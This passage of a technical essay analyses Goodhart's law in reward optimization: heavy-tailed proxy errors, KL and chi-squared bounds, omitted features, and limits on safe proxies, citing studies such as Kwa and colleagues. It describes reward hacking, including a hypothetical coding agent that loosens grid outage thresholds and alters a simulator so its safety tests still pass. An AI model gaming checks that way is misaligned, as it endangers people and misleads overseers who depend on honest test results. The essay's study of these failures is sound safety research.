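| School, original scores | 120° | −0.50 | 0.58 |
| Wahi, proxy B | 73° | 0.30 | −0.43 |

With the school's original scores, steepest ascent replaces ordinary lessons directly with the exploit, so E[u] falls from the first step and is −0.82 when the ordinary lessons run out, but tilting raises E[u] at first. With Wahi's proxy B, the angle is below 90 degrees, so steepest ascent briefly raises true reward, while tilting lowers it from the start.

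Tilting also never reaches an edge, because it leaves every action some probability, so its path bends gradually where steepest ascent turns sharply. In the drilling example, E[u] peaks at about 1.15 under tilting, compared with 1.33 under steepest ascent. Under both, E[u] then falls because drilling increasingly replaces good lessons as ordinary ones become scarce.

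## How far true utility can fall

In the tables so far, the chosen scores determined how far true utility fell. A more general answer needs an assumption about the proxy's error, x = r − u. Defining x this way assumes nothing by itself, since every action has such an error. The simplest assumption is that x is independent of u under the base policy, which means that knowing an action's true utility doesn't help predict the proxy's error on it.

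### Independent errors

Suppose a school can choose among a huge number of lessons, and that u and x both have normal distributions with mean zero and variances σ_u² and σ_x². Among lessons with a given r, the density of a particular u is proportional to

exp(−u²/2σ_u² − (r − u)²/2σ_x²).

This is a normal curve in u, and it peaks where u/σ_u² = (r − u)/σ_x². The peak of a normal curve is also its mean, so

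E[u | r] = r σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_x²).

If learning and luck have equal variance, a lesson that scores 6 points above average adds 3 points of learning on average. The other 3 points are luck, and this gap is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The gap grows with r, but expected true utility, E[u | r], also rises without limit.

For tilting, independence gives the stronger result that E[u] never falls as β rises, as long as Z is finite, even if the distributions are not normal. The factor exp(βr) equals exp(βu) exp(βx), and if x is independent of u, exp(βx) cancels in the rescaling. The distribution of u then changes exactly as if the school had tilted on u itself. Tilting also shifts the error, which adds to the KL divergence without changing u.

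Best-of-n and a rule that keeps only actions with proxy reward r above some cutoff k both multiply each action's probability by a factor that never decreases as r rises. If the errors in r are independent of true utility u, the factor averaged over those errors never decreases as u rises either. E[u] therefore can't end up below its starting value, though it can rise and then fall back.

Whether it does depends on how fast the tail probability of the error, P(x > k), shrinks as k grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually exceeds exp(−ck) for every positive c, and light-tailed otherwise. In this example, lessons are equally likely to have u = 0 or u = 1, and the error follows a standard normal, an exponential with P(x > k) = exp(−k), or a power law with P(x > k) = 1/k³ for k above 1. The table gives E[u] among the lessons that pass the cutoff. E[u] starts at 0.5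 in each case.

| Cutoff for r | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

A lesson with u = 1 can pass with one point less error than a lesson with u = 0. With normal error and a cutoff of 10, this makes it about 15,000 times as likely to pass. With exponential error, it is 2.7 times as likely to pass at any cutoff of 1 or more. With power-law error and a cutoff of 100, it is only 3% more likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence about u.

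Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general version. Suppose that the error x is independent of u and has a heavy, well-behaved tail, and that u has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then E[u] among actions with r above the cutoff returns to its unselected average as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and u has no upper limit, E[u] grows without limit. They call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although true utility falls only from its peak to the average it would have had without selection.

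They also simulated best-of-n, with n up to 65,536. True utility had twice the standard deviation of the error, except in one case where the error's variance was infinite. With normal error, true utility rose throughout. With moderately heavy tails, it rose and then declined in all six combinations they tried. In five of them, the decline began somewhere around a hundred or a thousand draws. With the infinite-variance error, true utility never rose significantly above its starting average of zero. So even when a proxy mostly reflects true utility in ordinary use, taking more than a few hundred draws can lower true utility.

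### Correlation among the top-scoring options

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) ask how well the proxy correlates with the goal within the top-scoring fraction of options.

With independent normal errors, the correlation between proxy reward and true utility among the selected options tends to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If it is 0.9 overall, it is about 0.54 among the top 1% and about 0.36 among the top one in a million. It shrinks because the selected options have similar proxy rewards, so differences in proxy reward explain less of the variation in true utility. True utility keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign".

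With power-law errors, the correlation can become negative, so that a higher score within the selected group predicts slightly lower true utility. In the example above, lessons with u = 0 that pass a cutoff of 10 have an average r of 15, while those with u = 1 average 14.5. The worse lessons needed larger errors to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further a lesson tends to exceed the cutoff.

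For a goal with an upper limit and power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb that selection may become counterproductive once the fraction of options kept is smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is about half of all options, and at 0.99 it is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't apply to every distribution. When they gave the goal a power-law tail too, with a ratio of 1/256, selection became counterproductive only around the top one in four million.

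They also report computations with log-normal error in which the average goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they warn that the numerical results may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it can't last, because under Kwa and colleagues' theorem, which covers log-normal error, the average eventually returns to its starting value.

### When the error depends on true utility

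Independence is a strong assumption, and it does not hold in the three-action table. The proxy's error there is 0 for an ordinary lesson, 0 for a good one and 3 for the exploit, so all of the error falls on the one harmful action. Which actions receive the error matters more here than its size. If 1% of lessons, whatever their kind, received 3 undeserved points instead, the error would have the same distribution. But tilting at t = 10 would then give an average true utility of 0.50 instead of −0.04, and further pressure would move the average towards 1 instead of −1.

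Reward models probably resemble the original table more than the independent version. A judge who likes confident answers will overrate confident-sounding wrong answers, which become more common as optimization proceeds.

Some kinds of dependence are harmless. If u and x are jointly normal with covariance c, then

E[u | r] = r (σ_u² + c) / (σ_u² + σ_x² + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance of u and r under the base policy, so if the proxy starts out positively correlated with true utility, raising proxy reward always raises true utility. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the corresponding formula for selection above a cutoff and conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. That conclusion relies on their assumption that u varies more than x. If u has variance 1, x has variance 4, and c is −1.5, each extra point of r lowers u by a quarter of a point,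 without limit. But this proxy is negatively correlated with true utility from the start, which a developer could notice.

When true utility u and the proxy's error are not jointly normal, u can stop rising with the proxy r even if the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which u is a standard normal and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when u is between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of u. If the larger error applied everywhere, selecting for high r would raise E[u] without limit. Removing the error outside that range makes the proxy more accurate about the best actions but worse to optimize, because a very high r then almost always comes from an action with u between −1 and 1 and a large positive error, so E[u] stays bounded. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it is actually 1, because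 light-tailed errors still favour the best actions within that range.

True utility can fall well below its starting value when the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and options with a low goal are more likely to have huge errors. As the cutoff rises, the average goal tends to zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an error of a given size then indicates an even lower goal. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, the average goal falls to minus infinity. The error there has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier for worse options.

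### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no distance

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail to limit the damage from optimizing a proxy reward if that reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy. For any average proxy reward, however high, and any KL divergence from the base policy, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that divergence. The proof doesn't assume that the proxy's error is independent of true utility.

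A policy can raise the probability of outputs with proxy reward above a very high cutoff k to a small number p, without changing the relative odds among those outputs or among the rest. The average proxy reward then rises by at least about p × k. The KL divergence is roughly p log(p / P(r > k)), where P(r > k) is the original probability of those outputs. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, log(1 / P(r > k)) grows more slowly than k, so with a large enough k, the gain can be large while p and the KL divergence are tiny.

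Suppose r has the power-law tail P(r > k) = 1/k³. Raising the probability of r > 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds 15 points to the average of r and produces a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of r > 1,000,000 from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 also adds 15 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If r were normal with the same standard deviation, adding 15 points would require a KL divergence of at least 150.

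The second policy behaves like the base policy 99,999 times in 100,000. If true utility u lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues show that whenever u is light-tailed, its average must approach the base policy's average as KL tends to zero. If u is heavy-tailed, this guarantee no longer holds, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier forum version of the work, notes that average utility could fall to minus infinity.

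The forum version warns that somebody who sees only such a policy's outputs might struggle to tell it from the base policy. A reader replied that training would have to sample some of the extreme outputs to learn them, and that rewards so large should be trivial to spot as outliers. The post's author accepted the point and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, proxy reward and KL would more likely both grow, so true utility could grow too. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target. A policy can then raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and offset the extra KL by letting the quality of its other outputs fall back towards the base policy's.

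The researchers tested this on Pythia 1B, a small language model. A reward model's score served as true utility, and the proxy was that score plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. With a KL target of 0.5 and no limit on the reward, the proxy passed a billion and the model wrote long strings of "the". This confirms that a KL target may fail to limit a heavy-tailed reward. But the researchers built the heavy tail into the proxy themselves, and the published sample is obviously broken text, whereas the theorem describes a nearly invisible exploit.

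### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail.

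Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for strings that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output, and Llama would write it with a probability of about exp(−1340). A policy that used this string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward for a KL of 13, a far smaller gain per unit of KL than in the power-law example.

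This is decent evidence that these two models' rewards are light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. It is weaker evidence about the error, which is what the theorems on independent errors concern, because heavy tails in u and x could in principle cancel, though Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely. Other rewards may behave differently. The forum version points out that wealth and financial returns are heavy-tailed, and that agents which exploit bugs in physics simulators often produce values thousands of times larger than normal.

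Light-tailed errors that are independent of true utility should keep true reward from falling, yet Gao and colleagues found that it falls when a language model optimizes a reward model hard enough. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true utility, although OpenAI's reward models might also have had heavier tails than the open ones. If they are right about dependence, the three-action table describes existing reward models better than the theory of heavy tails does.

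Later work has mostly studied remedies. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists reward-model scores among heavy-tailed quantities and cites Kwa and colleagues, whose measurements suggest nearly the reverse. In their own experiments, Zhang, Li and colleagues either made the tails heavy artificially or attacked the reward model with chosen tokens. In both settings, a penalty on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case, kept the proxy closer to a separate "gold" reward than a KL penalty did.

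Developers can also set upper and lower limits on the reward, which rules out heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues caution that a limit can introduce its own error. For instance, if a stock-trading system's rewards are clipped, all losses beyond the lower limit receive the same reward, so the system has no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

### What a limit on distance can guarantee

If the error is bounded, a limit on KL does guarantee something. Let M be the difference between the largest and smallest values of x. Wahi shows that

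growth in the gap ≤ M √(KL/2).

The proof has two steps. First, moving a share of probability from some actions to others changes the average error by at most M times that share. Second, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the share to √(KL/2).

In the school's table, M is 3. At t = 10 the KL divergence is 1.36, so the bound allows the gap to grow by up to 2.47, but it grows by only 1.04. Some of the slack comes from Pinsker's inequality, which allows up to 82% of the policy's probability to move when only 58% has. The rest comes from using the worst case, in which all of this probability moves from the most underrated action to the most overrated one. In the table, much of it moves to good lessons.

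The change in true utility is at least the gain in E[r] minus the most the bound allows the gap to grow. Here that minimum is 0.93 − 2.47 = −1.54, which is useless because E[u] starts at 0.08 and can't go below −1, so it can't fall by more than 1.08 anyway. Lighter pressure doesn't help either. For a small β, tilting raises E[r] by β times the variance of r, while the bound allows the gap to grow by βM/2 times the standard deviation of r. The bound therefore guarantees that true utility rises at first only if the standard deviation of r exceeds M/2. In the school's table, the standard deviation is 0.34 and M/2 is 1.5.

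The KL bound ignores everything about the proxy except its worst error. Laidlaw and colleagues use ρ, the correlation between r and u under the base policy, which must be positive. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = the sum of p(a)²/b(a) over all actions, minus 1.

This measure reacts much more strongly to rare actions that become common. In the power-law example, the policy with a KL of 0.0003 has a χ² of about 100 million. (The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), so Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a close relative.)

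Let z be the rise in E[r], measured in standard deviations of r under the base policy, and let σ_u be the standard deviation of u there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

change in E[u] ≥ σ_u (z − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same information and find the worst true utility consistent with it. Written in the same notation, their bound is

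change in E[u] ≥ σ_u (ρz − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − z²)).

This result follows from splitting u into the part that a regression on r would predict under the base policy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with r. The predicted part rises by ρz. A policy at a given χ² can shift the mean of any score by at most √χ² standard deviations. Since the shift in r accounts for z² of the χ², the remainder can fall by at most √(χ² − z²) of its own standard deviations. In the school's table at t = 10, the predicted part rises by 0.48, and the remainder can fall by up to 0.60.

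| Bound | What one must know | Lowest possible change in E[u] at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Range of the error, with r and u on one scale | −1.54 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | ρ, χ² and both standard deviations | −0.124 |
| Liu and colleagues | The same | −0.116 |

The actual change is −0.116. The last bound is exact here because, with three actions, the remainder can vary only in size and sign. With more actions, the true outcome may be much better than the bound.

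The two chi-squared bounds reach zero at the same point, where z² = (1 − ρ²)χ². So the newer bound guarantees an improvement only when the older one does, though it gives a better estimate of the size. In the school's table, both guarantee that true utility is above its starting value until t = 20/3, exactly when true utility drops below that value. Neither guarantees that training can find a policy with a positive bound, and true utility can fall from its peak even while the bound is positive.

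### The bounds in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training penalty and tested it in several simulators and a language model. In tasks with many steps, they applied the penalty to visit counts, because a small change in each action can lead to very different situations. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

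| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visit counts | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Any of these penalties prevents the collapse. In the glucose simulator, most of the further gain comes from basing the penalty on visit counts, since a KL penalty on visit counts reached −48.9. For the language model, which writes a single response, penalizing visit counts is equivalent to penalizing actions, and the advantage of χ² over KL is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because the strength of each penalty was chosen using the true reward,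 which would be impossible in a real application.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing ρ according to the worst-case return. Their policies did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case and remained competitive on the actual true reward. But they concede that there is no principled way to choose ρ, and their values range from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues' policies sometimes visited situations that the base policy never reaches, because the network that estimates how far the policy has moved had received too little training. No guarantee applies in those situations, because the correlation under the base policy doesn't limit how bad they can be.

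Estimating ρ from data has the same problem as estimating the covariances. If a sample of the school's lessons happens to contain no exploit, the estimated correlation is 1. Both chi-squared penalties are then zero, and the bounds wrongly guarantee an improvement at every pressure.

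## Why neglected values tend to lose

The bounds above limit how far true utility can fall, but they are no reason to expect a fall. A proxy can underrate an action as well as overrate it. Armstrong points out in *The reverse Goodhart problem* that for any true utility u, the function u′ = 2r − u differs from the proxy r by the same amount as u does, but in the opposite direction. So if r overrates an action relative to u, it underrates that action relative to u′.

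The school's ordinary lesson, good lesson and exploit have r values of 0, 1 and 2 and u values of 0, 1 and −1, so their u′ values are 0, 1 and 5. Tilting on r then gives these averages.

| t | E[r] | E[u] | E[u′] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.04 | −0.04 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 1.90 | −0.83 | 4.63 |

E[u′] rises with every step and ends far above the proxy. We can't tell the two cases apart by the size of the proxy's error, because the mean squared error under the base policy is 0.09 for both utilities. The correlation with r is higher for u′ (0.90 against 0.58), but both correlations are positive, so both utilities rise at first.

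Armstrong concludes that anyone who expects a fall must know something about u beyond the fact that r is imperfect. His earlier post, *All I know is Goodhart*, makes the same point with probabilities. If every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel on average, and the best available policy is to maximize the proxy. In his example, a factory's proxy counts straight pieces of metal while its true utility counts nails. We expect a powerful optimizer to produce a great deal of metal and few nails. We'd be baffled by an owner whose real goal was twice the metal minus the nails, because we know something about what people want.

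Some readers of the post thought the symmetry was a trick, because the definition of u′ contains r. If gross domestic product (GDP) is the proxy for human flourishing, it is bound to be related to "twice GDP minus flourishing", however high it goes. The only reason to expect it to track flourishing is that the two have moved together so far, and that may not last in unprecedented conditions. This is a fair reply, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the usual one. If the correlation merely disappears, true utility should drift back towards its average, as it does in Kwa and colleagues' theorem on independent heavy-tailed errors. It would end below its starting point only if that point were better than what an optimizer indifferent to u would typically produce. A reader of the earlier post suggested that this is the real source of the problem, since people already live in unusually good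 conditions compared with a randomly arranged world.

### Features that compete for resources

The best-known argument for a fall comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their optimizer changes the state of the world directly instead of changing a policy's probabilities. The argument has five premises:

- The state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature people care about, and each feature has a floor below which it cannot go.
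- True utility rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same.
- Every feature uses up limited resources, so lowering one always frees resources for another.
- The proxy rises with some of the features and ignores at least one.
- The optimizer moves through affordable states until the proxy is as high as it can get.

If the process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state. Suppose one of them were still above that value. The optimizer could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy does count. This would raise the proxy, so the process had not reached its maximum.

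The second premise breaks Armstrong's symmetry. Let x and y be two features, with u = x + y and r = x. Then u′ = 2x − (x + y) = x − y, the utility of somebody who dislikes y. Maximizing x drives y to its minimum whichever utility is the true one, but only somebody who values y is worse off as a result. So the argument depends on the omitted features being mostly good, which is plausible if a designer leaves them out because they are hard to measure. It would be less plausible for a proxy that omitted pollution or crime, unless we list clean air and safety as the features instead.

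Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so true utility is the sum of the four values. Their squares can add up to at most 100, and the proxy counts only the first two values. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, true utility rises to 20, when all four values are 5, then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0.

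But if all four features start at 3, true utility starts at 12, and the same end point is an improvement. So the fall of the omitted features to their minimum is not enough to show harm, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the result "may not even be suboptimal". They therefore add a condition called compactness. It requires that, for every level of true utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that the available resources allow is closed and bounded, ignoring the floors. This means that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually either run out of resources or drop below the chosen level.

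They prove that, under compactness, true utility ends up below any given level if the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. They also prove that there is no such guarantee without compactness. Their main example of a compact problem is one with diminishing returns, where each extra unit of resources spent on a feature adds less utility than the last. Compactness fails if one trade stays worthwhile however many times it is made. For example, suppose x + y can be at most 5, true utility is u = x + 2y and the proxy is r = y. Each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes true utility, wherever the floors are.

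### Neth's objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth (2026) accepts the result about omitted features but argues that compactness is the wrong condition to add to it. His main example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, both at least 0. The feasible states are those with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y and the proxy is x. The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of about 6.64. Maximizing the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a true utility of about 4.25.

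The optimizer's starting point determines whether that is a loss. The middle column below shows the case where the optimizer doesn't change y until resources run out.

| Start | u at start | u when resources run out | u at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

True utility rises and then falls from both starting points, but only the first leaves people worse off. The example satisfies compactness, so compactness doesn't guarantee that true utility will end below its starting value. The lower limit on y protects the people who start at (2, 2). If y could fall to −1, their true utility would end at about 3.28, and if y could fall to −5, at about −0.68. The proxy gains only about 0.07 as y drops from 0 to −5, but an optimizer that responds only to x will still lower y to get that gain.

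Neth's second objection is that compactness is too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can't fall below some level, then every feasible state is at least that good, and (ignoring the floors) feasible states can have less and less of everything without end. Yet a lower limit makes no difference to the problem. Neth replaces x + y with a function that ranks all states in the same order but keeps utility between 0 and 1. The best state, the state that maximizes the proxy, and the damage are all the same as before, but compactness no longer holds.

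He proposes two other conditions. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state that maximizes true utility has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy puts all omitted features at their floors, so under this condition it cannot produce the best state. This conclusion is modest, close to the truism that the best way to maximize u is to maximize u.

*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor has lower true utility than the current state. Maximizing the proxy must then leave true utility lower than it was at the start. In the example, the condition holds at (3, 3), where true utility is 6 and no feasible state with y = 0 exceeds 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

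Neth defends Actual Balance with the case of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Its research may improve even if each paper becomes a little less significant. But if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for it. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states from better to worse, whereas compactness requires a utility scale.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is supposed to prove. Once we know that the omitted features end at their floors, assuming that all such states are worse than the present amounts to assuming that optimization ends badly. I think it is still an improvement on compactness, which concerns the shape of sets, because people can argue case by case about whether the proxy ignores something whose complete loss nothing else could make up for. The answer is probably yes for a department's standards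 or a school's interest in learning, but it is no for many small conveniences.

The two conditions correspond to two measures of loss, both of which subtract the true utility of the state where the proxy is highest. *Ideal proxy loss* subtracts it from the true utility of the best feasible state, and *actual proxy loss* subtracts it from the true utility of the present state. In the example, the ideal loss is about 2.40 from either starting point, while the actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). If the effort of finding out the true utility and maximizing it is equivalent to a loss of c in true utility, that effort gives a better result than maximizing the proxy only when c is less than the ideal loss.

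The theorem covers only the end of the process, not how long an optimizer takes to get there or what happens on the way, and Neth quotes Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead".

### Protecting what the proxy omits

One possible remedy in this model is to require the optimizer to leave every omitted feature unchanged. Any rise in a suitable proxy is then also a rise in true utility. Starting from (3, 3), an optimizer that holds y at 3 stops at a true utility of 6.58, within 1% of the best possible.

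Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider changing the proxy as the state changes. They define a feature's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In Neth's example, the scarcer feature always has the higher sensitivity, so a designer who kept switching the proxy to the lower of x and y would move towards the balanced optimum. They prove for the general case that if the proxy always covers the most and the least sensitive features, and everything else stays constant, the process converges on the best state. The proof relies on compactness and diminishing returns.

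Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements these remedies require. Nobody can hold community well-being constant, or work out its sensitivity, without some way to measure it. This is a serious objection to the guarantee of reaching the optimum. But a crude measure may be enough to keep a feature from getting much worse, and the gain from (3, 3) suggests that crude protection could help a lot.

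### Do values really compete?

The argument depends most on its third premise, that lowering any feature frees resources for the others. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarizes a relevant distinction from economists who study workers with several tasks. Tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on another harder, and complements if it makes that effort easier. When features are strong enough complements, neglecting one can lower the proxy as well as true utility.

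For instance, suppose a school divides 10 units of resources between test results x and pupils' health y, and sick pupils learn so little that x cannot exceed 2y. A school that maximizes results alone will choose x ≈ 6.7 and y ≈ 3.3, so it spends a third of its resources on health even though it doesn't value health. The third premise fails because cutting health below that point frees resources that cannot raise results. This protects only health that helps with exams. A painful condition that didn't affect a pupil's results would get nothing.

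The optimizer may also respond to more than the proxy. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt a model of employment by the economists Holmström and Milgrom to AI systems. In their version, an AI agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its output, with diminishing returns to each, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's priorities, which the agent has partly absorbed. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than would be best, and generally get less.

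This result is less severe than a fall to the lowest possible value. Suppose two qualities are equally important but only one is measured, and the level of each is the square root of the effort spent on it.

| λ | Share of effort on the unmeasured quality | Total quality relative to the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 77% |
| Close to 1 | Close to 0% | 71% |

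When evaluation accounts for half of the agent's motivation, effort on the unmeasured quality falls by more than half, but total quality falls by only 5%. Severe neglect occurs only when nearly all of the agent's motivation comes from evaluation.

Wang and Huang call reward hacking a structural equilibrium that no alignment method avoids, partly because any evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality it measures. Having fewer dimensions does not by itself cause distortion, since a single number that added up all the qualities with the right weights would distort nothing. Their proof works because the evaluation gives some qualities no weight at all, which is again the premise of omission. They also argue that coverage shrinks as agents get more tools, because any pair of tools can interact badly and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. An agent with 10 tools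 has 45 pairs to check, and one with 100 has 4,950. But these are counts of possible problems, and most of the pairs might matter very little.

### Counting everything, with the wrong weights

A proxy can include every feature people care about and still lead to a bad outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every such feature but trade the features off at the wrong rates. They prove that for every state in which no feature can increase without another decreasing, some proxy of this kind has its maximum exactly there. One such proxy is therefore highest at whichever of these states people like least. In their example, the proxy for an AI system that runs a restaurant rises with both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, but the system still sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve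 more meals.

They acknowledge that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that they are likely. Neth's example gives some idea of how wrong the weights must be. Let the proxy be x + wy, where the correct value of w is 1.

| Weight w on y | x at the end | y at the end | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
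| 0.05 or less | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight on beauty lowers true utility by less than 3%. The weight has to fall to about a twentieth of its correct value before the result is as bad as leaving beauty out. So here, including a neglected value helps even if its weight is badly wrong. The shape of the set of feasible states matters a great deal, as Cross and colleagues note, and where features trade off at a constant rate, a small mistake in the weights can push one of them to its minimum. With a weighted sum, though, such a mistake also lowers true utility only slightly, because the two features add nearly the same utility per unit of resources.

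### How much must a safe proxy contain?

To show that most proxies end badly, not just some, we need a probability distribution over proxies and true utilities. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) supply one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes without regard to the actions that led to them. In their model, a designer chooses such a proxy in advance. A highly capable agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

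Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy someone could choose knowing nothing about the environment or the true reward. For instance, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of competently maximizing an arbitrary objective, which might involve rearranging the world beyond recognition. They assume that the second value is much lower than the first, and call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two.

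They then prove a lower limit on the information about true reward that a safe proxy must carry:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V ‖ W).

Here V is the safety threshold, and W is the average true reward from maximizing the best uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. KL(V ‖ W) is the divergence between two coin tosses whose chances of heads are V and W. The number p measures how attainable outcomes are. A capable agent trying to bring about a given outcome has some average chance of success across the environments it might face, and p is the highest such average for any outcome.

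The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If the agent can't reach the outcome that the proxy ranks first, it will take the highest-ranked outcome that it can reach. The proxy must therefore rank a safe outcome above all the other reachable ones in each of the many situations that could arise. For example, a coding agent might run an electricity grid with a proxy based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both moves after seeing them, but cannot list every such move in advance.

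With V = 0.5, W = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is a small amount of data. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitively large numbers by supposing that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome, such as the complete future record of a software system, and that a proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts only the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, picking one out would take about ten bits, however long its full description. The conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare.

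The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so knowing that one outcome is terrible tells you nothing about another that differs from it by a single pixel. In practice, rewards are correlated, which is what makes reward models useful. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with identical rewards, but it still assumes that the groups are independent of one another. The limit stays high only if no group is easy to reach. If one broad group, such as "the grid keeps running as it does now", were attainable in half of all environments, 1/p would be at most 2. Marklund and colleagues argue that outcomes in one group tend to be attainable together or not at all, which would keep p low, but this is a further assumption.

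They also assume that knowing what people value reveals nothing about which results are attainable. Their gap between the two baselines, like Actual Balance, amounts to assuming that doing little is better than doing something drastic for the wrong reasons. I find that the most believable of their premises. The abstract's claim that the results cover any objective from modern industrial AI development is much harder to accept, because the proof relies so heavily on independence.

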